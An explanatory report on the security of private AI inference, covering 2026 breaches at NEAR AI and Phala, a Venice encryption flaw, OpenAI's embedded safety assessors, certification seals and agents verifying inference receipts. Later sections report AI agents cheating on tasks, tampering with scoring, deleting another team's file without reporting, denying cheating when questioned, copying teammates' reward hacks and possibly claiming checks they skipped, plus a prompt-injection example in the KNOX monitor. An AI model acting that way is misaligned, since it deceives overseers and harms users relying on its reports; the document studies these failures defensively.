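In November 2026, problems came to light at NEAR AI, Venice and Phala, three companies that sell private inference and advertise their use of TEEs. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), volunteers who read the public code and the attestations had done most of the checking before then. The security firm zkSecurity audited dstack, software on which all three services depend, in 2025. Miller knows of no other professional audit of it, and of no private-inference provider with a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws) that covers it.

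One of the most diligent reviewers was teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for using NEAR AI. It had published a review of every software image NEAR AI had released since July, dozens in all. In August, teemoon recorded that some administrative controls in the software that runs the AI models required no password. In September, it noted that only one other program, NEAR AI's own, stood between those controls and outside requests.

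Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker got past that program and ran malicious code on the server. The attack depended on two further flaws. In its account of the incident, teemoon writes that its audits "recorded the open door and missed both" flaws.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), dated 9 November, states that the attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users, as well as chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents running outside the TEE on an older system. Logs exposed the access keys of two business customers. On 8 November, the attacker could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored conversations or uploaded files from its private chat service.

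NEAR AI explains in its report that confidential computing does not protect against a flaw in the software inside the TEE. It blames a vulnerability in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models. It does not mention that it could have set the missing password, or that a flaw in its own program let the outside request through. Both details come from Miller, who links to the configuration files. A customer who read only the company's report would probably conclude that SGLang was entirely at fault.

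A user's app would probably have accepted the server throughout the attack, because the server had loaded the software that NEAR AI published, and taking over a running program doesn't change its measurement. Only someone who had read the code could have known there was a problem. Somebody had done so and published part of what they found about three months before the attack, but the controls still had no password in November.

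### Four reviews that missed the same flaw

Venice resells private inference from other companies and advertises end-to-end encryption, which is supposed to prevent even Venice from reading conversations. KTibow, a security researcher who writes about which companies serve the models that resellers offer, reported in November that the encryption left out one part of each request. Venice's server handles that part, so a malicious employee, or anyone who broke into the server, could have used it to read the answers. This design weakness put Venice's promise in doubt, whether or not anyone had exploited it.

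Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March and missed it each time. Miller wrote one of those reviews, and Juraj Bednar, who had built software to encrypt requests to Venice, wrote two.

Reviewers who read the same code with similar expectations can easily make the same mistake, so four reviews may not provide four layers of protection. KTibow had come to Venice with a different question, about who was serving the models. One example can't show that this different approach led to the discovery, but it suggests that a provider would gain more from a reviewer with unusual interests than from another review of the usual kind.

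The published code still has some value. Outsiders could not have examined any of the code at a conventional AI service, so KTibow would have had much less to work with.

### Phala's unprotected server

The trouble at Phala came to light through a test by the security researcher HD Moore. He put canaries, which are fake secrets that nobody would have an honest reason to use, in prompts to many AI providers and waited to see whether anyone tried to use them. Any attempt meant that the provider had suffered a breach or had misused its customers' data.

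A canary tests what happens to the data without needing access to the provider's code or hardware. It works on companies that offer no attestation and on companies whose attestations are accurate but irrelevant to data handling. A provider can't easily pass the test by behaving well only for suspected testers, because a prompt containing a planted secret looks like any other.

Phala runs all of its AI models in TEEs and presents this as evidence that it keeps none of its customers' data. But the server the intruders reached was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. Miller, citing Phala's incident report, adds that the intruders also had to break into a monitoring system outside the TEE. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

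Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems at Phala, where production traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode. As at NEAR AI, customers' data was still at risk after an outsider had published a warning.

### What happened when OpenRouter stopped sending traffic

Many of Phala's customers reached it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to AI models at many hosting companies. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on 22 November, lists what the company did after working with the researchers. It dropped three providers and notified every customer who might have been affected. It also removed 125 endpoints (connections to particular models at particular providers) from the group offered to customers who wanted their data deleted immediately. Some of those removals were precautions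 and do not mean the provider did anything wrong.

OpenRouter did not name the providers it dropped, but according to Miller, they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that thefts at AI hosting companies had been going on for months.

OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic. In the month up to 11 November, it sent Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, and after that date it sent none.

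A person who has 20 exchanges a day with an AI service, at 1,024 tokens each, uses about 20,000 tokens a day. Between two and four million such people would have had to leave Phala at once to remove as much of its business as OpenRouter did. They would also have had to know about the problem, and OpenRouter's traffic to Phala stopped several days before the researchers published their findings.

OpenRouter lost very little by comparison. It handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, so Phala accounted for at most 0.3% of its traffic. A reseller with hundreds of connections can drop one provider and send the requests to another, while the dropped provider loses most of its income. The reseller therefore has far more influence over the provider than any customer does, and can use it without persuading customers to do anything.

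Users can't rely on resellers to do the checking. OpenRouter listed endpoints as suitable for customers who wanted no data kept, then learned from outside researchers that some providers were not following their own policies. It is now adapting the researchers' method to run such tests continually, and is checking whether providers secretly forward requests to other companies. Both are good ideas, but OpenRouter had not been doing either before. Venice is also a reseller, and the weakness there was on its own server.

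By 22 November, OpenRouter could link to public notices from three affected providers (Novita, Phala and Together). Together's notice concerns prompts that leaked in June and July. OpenRouter says that some affected providers had not published anything, but that it had told the affected users in every case. Someone who dealt directly with a provider that had published nothing would have had to rely on that provider to contact them.

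Other business customers can apply similar pressure on a smaller scale. The browser company Brave uses NEAR AI for its assistant, Leo, and NEAR AI advertises this as "verified by Brave". A company like Brave can employ an engineer to check attestations on behalf of all its users, negotiate a contract that requires the supplier to report incidents, and leave if the supplier breaks it. It can't expect attestations to reveal a flaw like the one in November, so the contract and the engineer's review of the code may matter more than routine attestation checks.

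### Inspectors inside OpenAI

None of these reviewers could examine how a company trains its models or what its employees know about the models' faults, because the company would have to let them in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four organisations whose staff will examine its work from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of what most of them will do, and the table adds details from Transluce's announcement.

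| Assessor | Subject of the assessment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training through rewards), including failures that existing tests may have missed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended |
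| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training |

No one can answer any of these questions from a per-response proof. A FlashProve proof would be just as valid if training had taught the model to deceive people. An assessor can also find out whether a company knew how often its filter failed, and what it did about the failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says outside assessments are useful for measuring what a model can do and for testing its safeguards.

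Assessors can also look at records that cover thousands of conversations. Transluce will see many transcripts from earlier training and testing, along with models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four areas of investigation, including whether models have tried to subvert controls while OpenAI's employees were using them. A customer could not learn this even from a perfect proof for every answer.

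However, an assessor's report doesn't show which model a customer is using on a given day, or what software surrounds it. OpenAI has explained that an AI agent's performance depends partly on its "harness", the set-up that gives it tools and helps it recover from mistakes. If a company puts the assessed model into a different harness, the assessment doesn't cover the resulting product.

### How free the inspectors are

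The terms vary, and some are restrictive. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. The pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for further access. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

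Transluce has protections as well. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace. It controls the wording of its report and will disclose what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how any refusals affected its conclusions. The complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

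Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so in its report, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

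In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none has access to OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find things the outsiders have overlooked. This objection is serious because assessors who choose from a list of documents can investigate only what they already suspect. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

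*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. Security researchers commonly give companies this time, since publishing a flaw too early helps attackers. But in the meantime, people keep using the product without knowing about the problem.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. It will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement closely resembles contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but treating it as an independent verdict on them would be a mistake.

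### Auditors under the White House accord

OpenAI presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary promises that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that Altman had promised more. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

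If both deadlines hold, the companies could choose their auditors a month before those standards exist. That would give the auditors time to learn how the companies work, but a company could also pick a firm it expects to interpret the standards leniently.

An auditor with enough access could answer many of the questions that the November incidents raised. It could check whether production servers are running in a test mode, whether anyone reads the warnings that volunteers publish, and whether incident reports leave out embarrassing details. It could also find out whether a company sends proofs with every answer or only with answers to customers who are likely to check them. These questions concern how a company behaves over months, so a proof about one answer can't settle them.

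The auditors will work for the companies they examine. Whether they ask such questions and publish what they find depends on their contracts and on who can dismiss them. People in the confidential-computing survey were more comfortable with outside reviewers than with a company's own staff, but an outside reviewer can still depend on the company for money.

### When the worse websites had the seal

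In the early 2000s, many websites paid organisations to certify their privacy practices and displayed the organisations' seals. The best known was TRUSTe, whose seal appeared on eBay and Microsoft pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with these seals deserved more trust than sites without them.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor to see how websites actually behaved. The company's software visited sites automatically, entered a different email address in each sign-up form, and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that each site offered for download on separate virtual computers and looked for spyware. Edelman sat on the company's advisory board and disclosed this in the paper.

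Of roughly half a million popular websites, 924 had a TRUSTe seal. Based on its tests, SiteAdvisor classed 50 of these (5.4%) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without the seal.

A seal is useful to a visitor only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with about 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

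To test whether sites that sought seals did worse simply because they were more complicated and had more ways to fail an automated test, Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. The seal was still associated with worse behaviour. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A site with something to hide gains more from a seal than a site that people already trust, so if the seal is easy to get, less trustworthy sites are more likely to apply for it.

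TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year. Its standards covered privacy policies and did not prohibit spyware or large amounts of junk mail. By Edelman's count, it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not concluded from any of them that a member needed to change anything. It had revoked only two sites' seals in ten years. TRUSTe earned a fee for each site it approved and nothing for those it rejected, so being stricter would have reduced its revenue.

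TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an earlier version of the study appeared. It replied that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Those figures are compatible with Edelman's results, because an applicant could rewrite its privacy policy, pass the review and go on sending junk mail. Part of the disagreement arose because SiteAdvisor measured some behaviour that TRUSTe had never promised to police, but a visitor who saw the seal on a sign-up page would probably not have known that the seal didn't cover it.

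A rival certifier, BBBOnLine, did better. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal, about 1%, failed the tests. With so few sites, the difference from ordinary websites could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the seal attracted bad sites. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and also required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own rules.

### What the seals imply for AI auditors

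Adverse selection arises when companies choose whether to seek a seal. If the accord makes all six companies hire an auditor, nobody can tell a good company from a bad one by whether it has hired one. A market in safety badges for smaller chatbots would be closer to the one Edelman studied. A company like the fictional maker of ALICE Finance Copilot would have more to gain from a badge than a company that people already trust, and it would run little risk of exposure, since few users open the evidence behind a badge.

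A firm that audits an AI company for a fee has the same reason as TRUSTe to avoid upsetting its client. Transluce refuses payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not all of them. It hopes to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much it can see, so it still has some reason to be tactful. Transluce has promised to publish the requests that OpenAI refuses, which is a partial safeguard because other people can then judge whether the access was adequate.

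Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they carelessly approve a bad site, and requiring them to publish the complaints they receive. Both ideas would suit AI auditors. Liability would give an auditor a financial reason to be strict, which TRUSTe never had. Published complaints would let outsiders like KTibow and Phillips see whether anyone had acted on their warnings.

Careful review is also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it eventually stopped accepting new applicants. AI services change much faster than the websites it reviewed did. Meta releases a new version of WhatsApp's basic server software about once a week, while Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. An auditor working at that pace would finish examining one version after several others had replaced it. The auditor would therefore have to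 judge how the company makes and checks its changes, and leave the individual releases to software and to anyone willing to read them.

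## Whether AI agents could check on a person's behalf

A personal AI agent that already collects answers for its owner could also check the evidence behind them. The parts it would need exist as drafts and prototypes. A small, fixed program can do this checking well, but a language model's statement that it has checked an answer is weak evidence that it did.

### From receipt to decision

Suppose someone asks their agent whether to buy ALICE shares, and the agent puts the question to several financial chatbots. It could deal with each chatbot like this:

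1. The agent sends the question together with a new random number, so that the chatbot can't reuse an old receipt.
2. The chatbot returns an answer and a receipt, which is a signed, machine-readable record covering the question, the answer and the random number.
3. The agent validates the receipt. It checks the signature, confirms that the signing key belongs to an attested program, and hashes the question and answer to see whether they match.
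4. It applies its owner's policy. For questions about money, for example, the policy might accept only certain models, running in software whose measurement is on a trusted list.
5. It uses the answer, rejects it and relies on another chatbot, or passes it on with a warning.

The owner doesn't have to look at any of this unless the agent flags an answer.

### What a receipt lets the agent confirm

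The July 2026 draft of Tsyrulnikov's Attested Inference Receipt has 16 required fields, and the service's signature covers all of them. The signature proves only that the service's program made the statements in them, so the draft sorts the fields by what else could confirm them.

| Required fields | What could confirm them |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the request and the response | The agent's own copies of both texts |
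| Hash of the model's files | A reference value from a source the agent trusts |
| Measurements of the software, and a hash of the hardware's attestation document | The attestation document itself, which the agent has to obtain and verify separately |
| Issuer, model name, model version, policy version, time, receipt number, sequence number, running time, peak memory, security mode, format identifier | No outside evidence |

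The last row contains 11 of the 16 fields, including the model's name. An agent checking for a particular model should therefore ignore the name and compare the hash of the model's files. Even a matching hash does not prove that the program used those files.

The draft has no field for a guardrail, and the operator can enter any text as the policy version. For an agent to confirm that ALICE's fact-checking filter had run, the filter would have to be part of the attested program, and somebody would have to have read that program and published its measurement.

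A service uses the security mode field to mark itself as either "production" or "evaluation". An agent making real decisions must reject any service marked "evaluation", which catches those that an honest operator has left in a test configuration. The agent must not trust a service more for being marked "production", because a dishonest operator would choose that label anyway.

So far, the format covers the TEE on the main processor but not the graphics processors that perform most of a large model's computation. Tsyrulnikov describes the existing software as a demonstration, and it enforces the full link between receipt and hardware only on Amazon's TEEs.

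### The case for giving agents the job

A program responds to a missing receipt the same way the thousandth time as the first. That consistency alone would be a large improvement over the behavior of the bank customers who typed in their passwords even though the padlock was missing.

Checking would also take the agent very little time, at least for some kinds of proof. An agent that collected 1,000 answers a day would spend about five seconds checking them at the speed Jin and colleagues measured for guardrail proofs. With FlashProve, the same number would take nearly five hours and 19 gigabytes of downloads, so the agent would have to check only the answers that mattered.

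An agent can also switch providers easily. If it has asked four chatbots and one fails the check, it can drop that one and use the other three, so a false alarm delays it by a few seconds and the owner does not learn to ignore warnings. It could keep a record of which providers fail most often and stop asking them.

A language model could also do some of the reading, which a fixed program can't. The reviewer teemoon published a warning about NEAR AI's unprotected controls months before the attack. An agent that looked for such warnings before sending a confidential question might have chosen another provider.

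### How earlier software got certificates wrong

Programs were checking certificates without human supervision long before AI agents existed, and many did it badly. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar et al., 2012) tested how software other than browsers validated website certificates. The researchers posed as an attacker on the network and presented certificates that a correct program would refuse, including a genuine one issued for a different domain. Many programs accepted them and sent confidential data to the attacker.

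The faulty software included Amazon's Java library for managing cloud computers, Amazon and PayPal code that online shops used to send payment details, and the instant messenger Trillian. Chase's Android banking app had perhaps the most damaging flaw, because anyone who controlled a Wi-Fi access point could have collected customers' login details.

The underlying cryptographic libraries were mostly correct, but developers used them wrongly, for several reasons:

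- **Confusing settings.** In the data-transfer library cURL, the setting for checking a server's name took the values 0, 1 or 2, and only 2 gave full protection. Amazon's developers set it to "true", which the software read as 1, and so disabled the check they meant to enable. PayPal's developers introduced the same bug while updating an earlier faulty version. Stenberg (2012), replying on cURL's mailing list, quoted the researchers' verdict that this interface was "almost perversely bad".
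- **Errors in unexpected places.** The text browser Lynx looked for a negative number as the sign of a failed check, but the library returned zero for some failures, including an untrusted signer.
- **Hidden layers.** Some apps relied on intermediate software that skipped the check, so their own developers could neither see the problem easily nor fix it.
- **Checks that someone had switched off.** Some developers disabled validation for testing and forgot about it. Others did so deliberately, while still telling users that the connection used encryption.

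Developers have presumably fixed most of these bugs since 2012, but software that checks AI receipts could easily have similar ones. Under Tsyrulnikov's draft, a program can validate a receipt's format and signature without examining the hardware's attestation. If a library returned "valid" at that point, a hurried developer could easily believe that it had checked the attestation too. The draft requires every checker to state which level of assurance it reached, which is meant to prevent this mistake.

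Georgiev and colleagues thought that proper testing during development should have exposed most of the flaws they found. The receipt format comes with 19 receipts for testing checkers, 17 of which a correct checker must reject. That is a good start, because a checker that accepts everything appears to work until someone gives it a bad receipt.

### When a language model reports that it checked

A developer could build the validation step in two ways. The agent's software could pass every receipt to a fixed verification program and withhold the answer if verification fails, whatever the language model writes. Or the developer could instruct the language model to verify receipts and rely on it to report the result. The second way takes less work, but the model could then write "I verified this answer" when it had skipped the check, misread the result, or taken a badge on a web page as proof.

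Recent tests give some reason to doubt that people could rely on AI agents to check for them. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

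If agents faked checks at the same rates, a person who received 20 answers a day would get a false assurance about once every six days from the best model and about 13 times a day from the worst. The true rates for receipts could be much lower, because agents mostly have a reason to cheat when a task is difficult, and running a verification program is easy. But an agent whose task is to deliver an answer would have a reason to cheat when a check failed, because it would then be unable to finish.

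The choice of model matters a great deal, which is a problem for people who want a checker independent of the big AI companies. They might run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computer. But according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's test.

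Asking the agent whether it really checked would not help much. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute questioned models about their conduct in hacking exercises. Every model it analysed had tried to cheat in some runs. The models did not consistently admit this, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have sincerely misunderstood the rules, but that does not help an owner who needs to know whether a check took place.

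Stricter instructions help more, but not enough. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on a set of hacking tasks and found that warnings not to cheat reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased it in four of the models.

These experiments don't show how a web-browsing agent would react to a certificate error, a security warning or a missing trust badge. Developers don't need that answer for certificates, because the browser the agent uses can refuse to load the page. Badges are harder to handle, because a model that treats one as evidence can be fooled just as a person can.

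### An attested record of every step

If an agent's own report is not enough, its owner could ask for a record that the agent can't alter. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) describe a system they built to produce such records for regulators who want to watch an AI agent at work before a company releases it. A personal agent could use the same method.

If a user asks an agent to fetch some product reviews, summarise them and email the summary to a colleague, KNOX runs the whole job inside trusted execution environments (TEEs).

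1. A language model called the planner reads the request, before the agent has seen anything from the web, and lists the exact actions that the job should require. The system combines this list with the applicable regulations, the permitted operations on the computer and the conditions for stopping.
2. A second model, the executor, carries out the job and proposes one action at a time.
3. A monitor compares each proposal with the list. If one of the reviews contains a hidden instruction to send the user's contacts to a stranger, the executor may fall for it, but the monitor blocks the action because it was not in the plan.
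4. The system records every action and every decision to allow or block it. It hashes each entry together with its position and the hash that came before, so that removing, changing or reordering an entry changes the final hash.
5. The hardware signs a summary that includes this final hash. One signature therefore covers the entire run, and several regulators can check it independently.

In tests with three executor models, the monitor's fixed comparisons blocked every unplanned action that an executor proposed and allowed every planned one. The monitor could not detect what a tool did internally, and by itself it stopped only 74% of a set of forbidden system operations. Restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest. All this added less than 1% to the running time.

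Data-protection law was harder, because no fixed comparison can decide whether a disclosure is legal. For instance, a hospital's agent may be allowed to send a patient's results to an insurer but not to a marketing company. KNOX uses another language model for these decisions. That model blocked all the forbidden disclosures by two of the executors but only 81.8% of those by the third. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of the permitted ones. These results differ sharply from those of the fixed comparisons, but the two kinds of check were applied to very different questions.

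A personal agent's plan could require it to verify the receipt before using the answer. The signed record would then show whether the verification program had run and what it returned, so nobody would need to rely on the agent's own report.

However, if the planner forgot to include the check, the agent could skip it and still produce a clean record. The monitor also requires exact matches, so it can block a harmless action that the planner failed to foresee. Regulators may not mind this, and Duddu and colleagues regard the share of blocked actions as useful information, but someone waiting for their agent to book a train would probably find it infuriating. The tools in the experiments were also simulations that returned placeholder text, which is tidier than what an agent would meet on the web.

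### Who checks the checking agent

Somebody also has to check the signed record. If another agent does that, its report needs evidence too, and so on without end.

Adding more agents can make checking less reliable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, that could see one another's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated as well, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. A reviewer that catches a false report may therefore not stop other agents from copying it. This is a reason to keep agents that act as checkers from seeing each other's reports.

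Checking is also harder when agents work in long chains. A personal agent might hire a travel agent that consults a pricing agent, and each might run in a different company's TEE. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists attestation across such chains among the field's unsolved problems. Tsyrulnikov's receipts avoid the problem because each covers only one answer from one model.

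The regress becomes manageable if each checker is much simpler than the thing it checks. Nobody can fully test a language model, but a receipt checker is a small program with a narrow job. Experts can read it and test it on bad receipts, or even prove parts of it correct, as Anthropic did for FlashProve's slower verifier. They have to do this only once per version rather than for every answer, and everyone who uses the program benefits.

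Where the program runs also matters. An agent in a company's cloud could falsely report that it ran a checker. If the owner's phone runs the final check, the owner has to trust the phone and the app but needs no further proof from the cloud.

Tsyrulnikov's draft lists the assumptions that remain after that: the TEE hardware works as its maker promises, the attested program reports accurately on what it processes, the signing key belongs to that program, and the hardware maker's certificates can be verified. Duddu and colleagues also trust the hardware makers, and they exclude attacks by people with physical access to the machine. For everyday questions, it is reasonable to accept these assumptions without checking further. The hardware assumptions concern a handful of companies whose products researchers constantly attack, so a serious flaw has a fair chance of becoming public.

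The assumption about the program is weaker, because it has to hold for every service separately. Forough and colleagues note that attestation evidence is only as useful as the recipient's ability to interpret it, and an agent interprets a measurement by looking it up on a list. Most owners would probably keep the list that came with the agent rather than write their own. If the same company sold the agent and one of the chatbots, it could list its own chatbot and leave out its competitors', and every check would still work correctly. The list should therefore come from an organisation that sells neither agents nor chatbots.

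## How many people need to check for everyone to be protected

Checking every AI answer would take most people more time than it could save them. But a few hundred checks, scattered at random over millions of answers, can expose a provider that regularly skips its guardrail. This works only if the provider can't predict which answers someone will check and faces consequences if it's caught.

### Why ignoring the evidence can be rational

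Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

Herley's main example is phishing. About 0.37% of users fell for it each year, and if each victim spent ten hours sorting out the damage, the loss averaged 2.2 minutes per user per year. A user who studied web addresses for one minute a day to avoid phishing would spend 365 minutes a year to save at most 2.2. Herley valued users' time at $14.50 an hour, twice the US minimum wage. At that rate, a minute a day for 180 million American adults online came to $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for the victims' lost time.

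Checking AI answers does no better on this test. Someone who receives 20 answers a day and takes 30 seconds to check each one would spend about 61 hours a year on it, worth about $880 at Herley's rate. If a bad answer took ten hours to fix, checking would have to catch about six a year to break even.

Checking is easier to justify when a single answer matters a great deal. For the person on Telegram who was thinking of putting $20,000 into a new token, 30 seconds of checking costs about 12 cents, so it is worth doing if it has a better than 1 in 165,000 chance of preventing the loss. Herley also noted that bank customers had little to lose because banks usually refunded stolen money, but nobody refunds a bad investment made on a chatbot's advice.

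### Replies to Herley

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities*, tested whether people weigh effort and risk in this way. They built an imitation bank and invited 150 people from Mechanical Turk to earn or keep up to $5 in it. They told participants the exact chance that a simulated hacker would empty their account (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much two-factor authentication would protect them. Using it meant typing in a code from a text message at every login.

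More than half of participants made the choice that was best for them financially, counting the value of their time, and they did so more often when the risk was higher. In the medium-risk groups, 58% chose well in the first game and 69% in the second. This supports Herley's view that users respond to costs, but many still chose badly. Redmiles and colleagues also calculated that urging everyone to use the extra protection could waste more than it saved, while urging only people who face high risks or low costs could produce a net gain.

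Unlike the participants, chatbot users cannot be told the odds that a provider has skipped its filter. They also get little help from experts in setting priorities. In *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*, Redmiles (2019) found experts unable or unwilling to say which of hundreds of recommended security habits matter most.

A check can be useful even if it hardly ever finds anything. Herley knew of no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm, but accepted that this was no reason to abolish certificates. Attackers may avoid a method because they expect someone to catch them. Checking an AI provider can also protect people who didn't check, since a provider that has to stop cheating one customer may have to stop cheating all of them. Herley compares the burden of a precaution with the harm that currently occurs, which leaves out the harm that would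 occur if nobody took precautions.

### A few hundred checks among millions of answers

Let *q* be the share of answers for which a provider skips its guardrail, and *c* the share of all answers that somebody checks, chosen at random. An answer exposes the provider only if the provider skipped the guardrail and somebody checked, which has a probability of *qc*. The provider therefore gets through one answer undetected with probability 1 − *qc*, and through *n* answers with probability (1 − *qc*)^*n*. The chance of at least one detection is

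1 − (1 − *qc*)^*n*

If the provider skips the guardrail on 1% of answers and people check 0.01% of them, *qc* is one in a million. The chance of detection is about 63% after one million answers and over 99% after five million.

If 250,000 people each receive 20 answers a day, they receive five million in total, and only 500 of those need to be checked. At 30 seconds each, 500 checks take a little over four hours, while checking all five million answers would take nearly 42,000 hours. Random checks could therefore pass Herley's test even though checking every answer fails it.

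The number of checks matters more than the share of answers checked. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMMACULATE* that the number of checks an auditor needs depends on how often the provider cheats and how certain the auditor wants to be, not on how many answers the provider produces.

| Share of answers without the guardrail | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of detection | Total time at 30 seconds per check |
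|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 250 hours |

Large providers are therefore easier to police than small ones. If a service produces 10,000 answers a day, its users would have to check 3% of a day's output to reach 299 checks, which is a lot to expect.

Random checks are also a poor defence against rare cheating. If a provider skipped the guardrail on one answer in a million, and people still checked 0.01% of answers, the chance of detection after five million answers would be 0.05%. Guo and colleagues limit their method to providers that cheat to save money, and assume that such a provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. Someone who wanted to mislead one particular person would almost certainly avoid detection.

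### When a check can miss the problem

The table assumes that every check of a bad answer reveals the problem. That is reasonable for guardrail proofs if the checker treats a missing proof as a failure, but some methods for checking the model are much less sensitive. Guo and colleagues compare a model's scores for possible next words with those the full-precision version would have given. Their test caught 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from the right model running at lower precision.

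Even a weak test can reveal cheating if an auditor repeats it enough. If the test detects only 1% of bad answers and the provider cheats on 10% of requests, the auditor needs about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once.

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the work of a proof by covering only part of the computation behind an answer. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, a company that intends to use the method commercially. In a test on the model Llama-2-70B, they divided the computation into 163 parts and proved five: the first, the last and three chosen at random from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 parts was wrong, each audit had a 3 in 161 chance, or 1.9%, of including it. A 95% chance of finding the fault would require 160 audits if it affected every answer, and about 16,000 if it affected only 1% of answers.

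### Cheating only the people who never check

The formula doesn't hold if the provider can tell who is likely to check. The chance of detection then depends on the share of checks among the answers where the provider cheats. If it cheats only people who never check, that chance is zero, however many answers it produces.

Providers could often make a good guess about which users will check. Most participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment either consulted other websites for every question or never did, so a person's past behaviour would have helped predict what they did next. A company that supplies proofs only on request also has a list of everyone who has asked for one.

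Guo and colleagues deal with this by having the auditor pose as an ordinary customer, ask ordinary questions and reveal the audit only after receiving the answer. The auditor would presumably need a new account fairly often, since the provider could treat a known auditor well. The questions also have to cover whatever the provider has a reason to cheat on. For example, the maker of ALICE Finance Copilot could run its fact-checker for every question except those about ALICE stock, and an auditor who asked only about mortgages would find nothing wrong.

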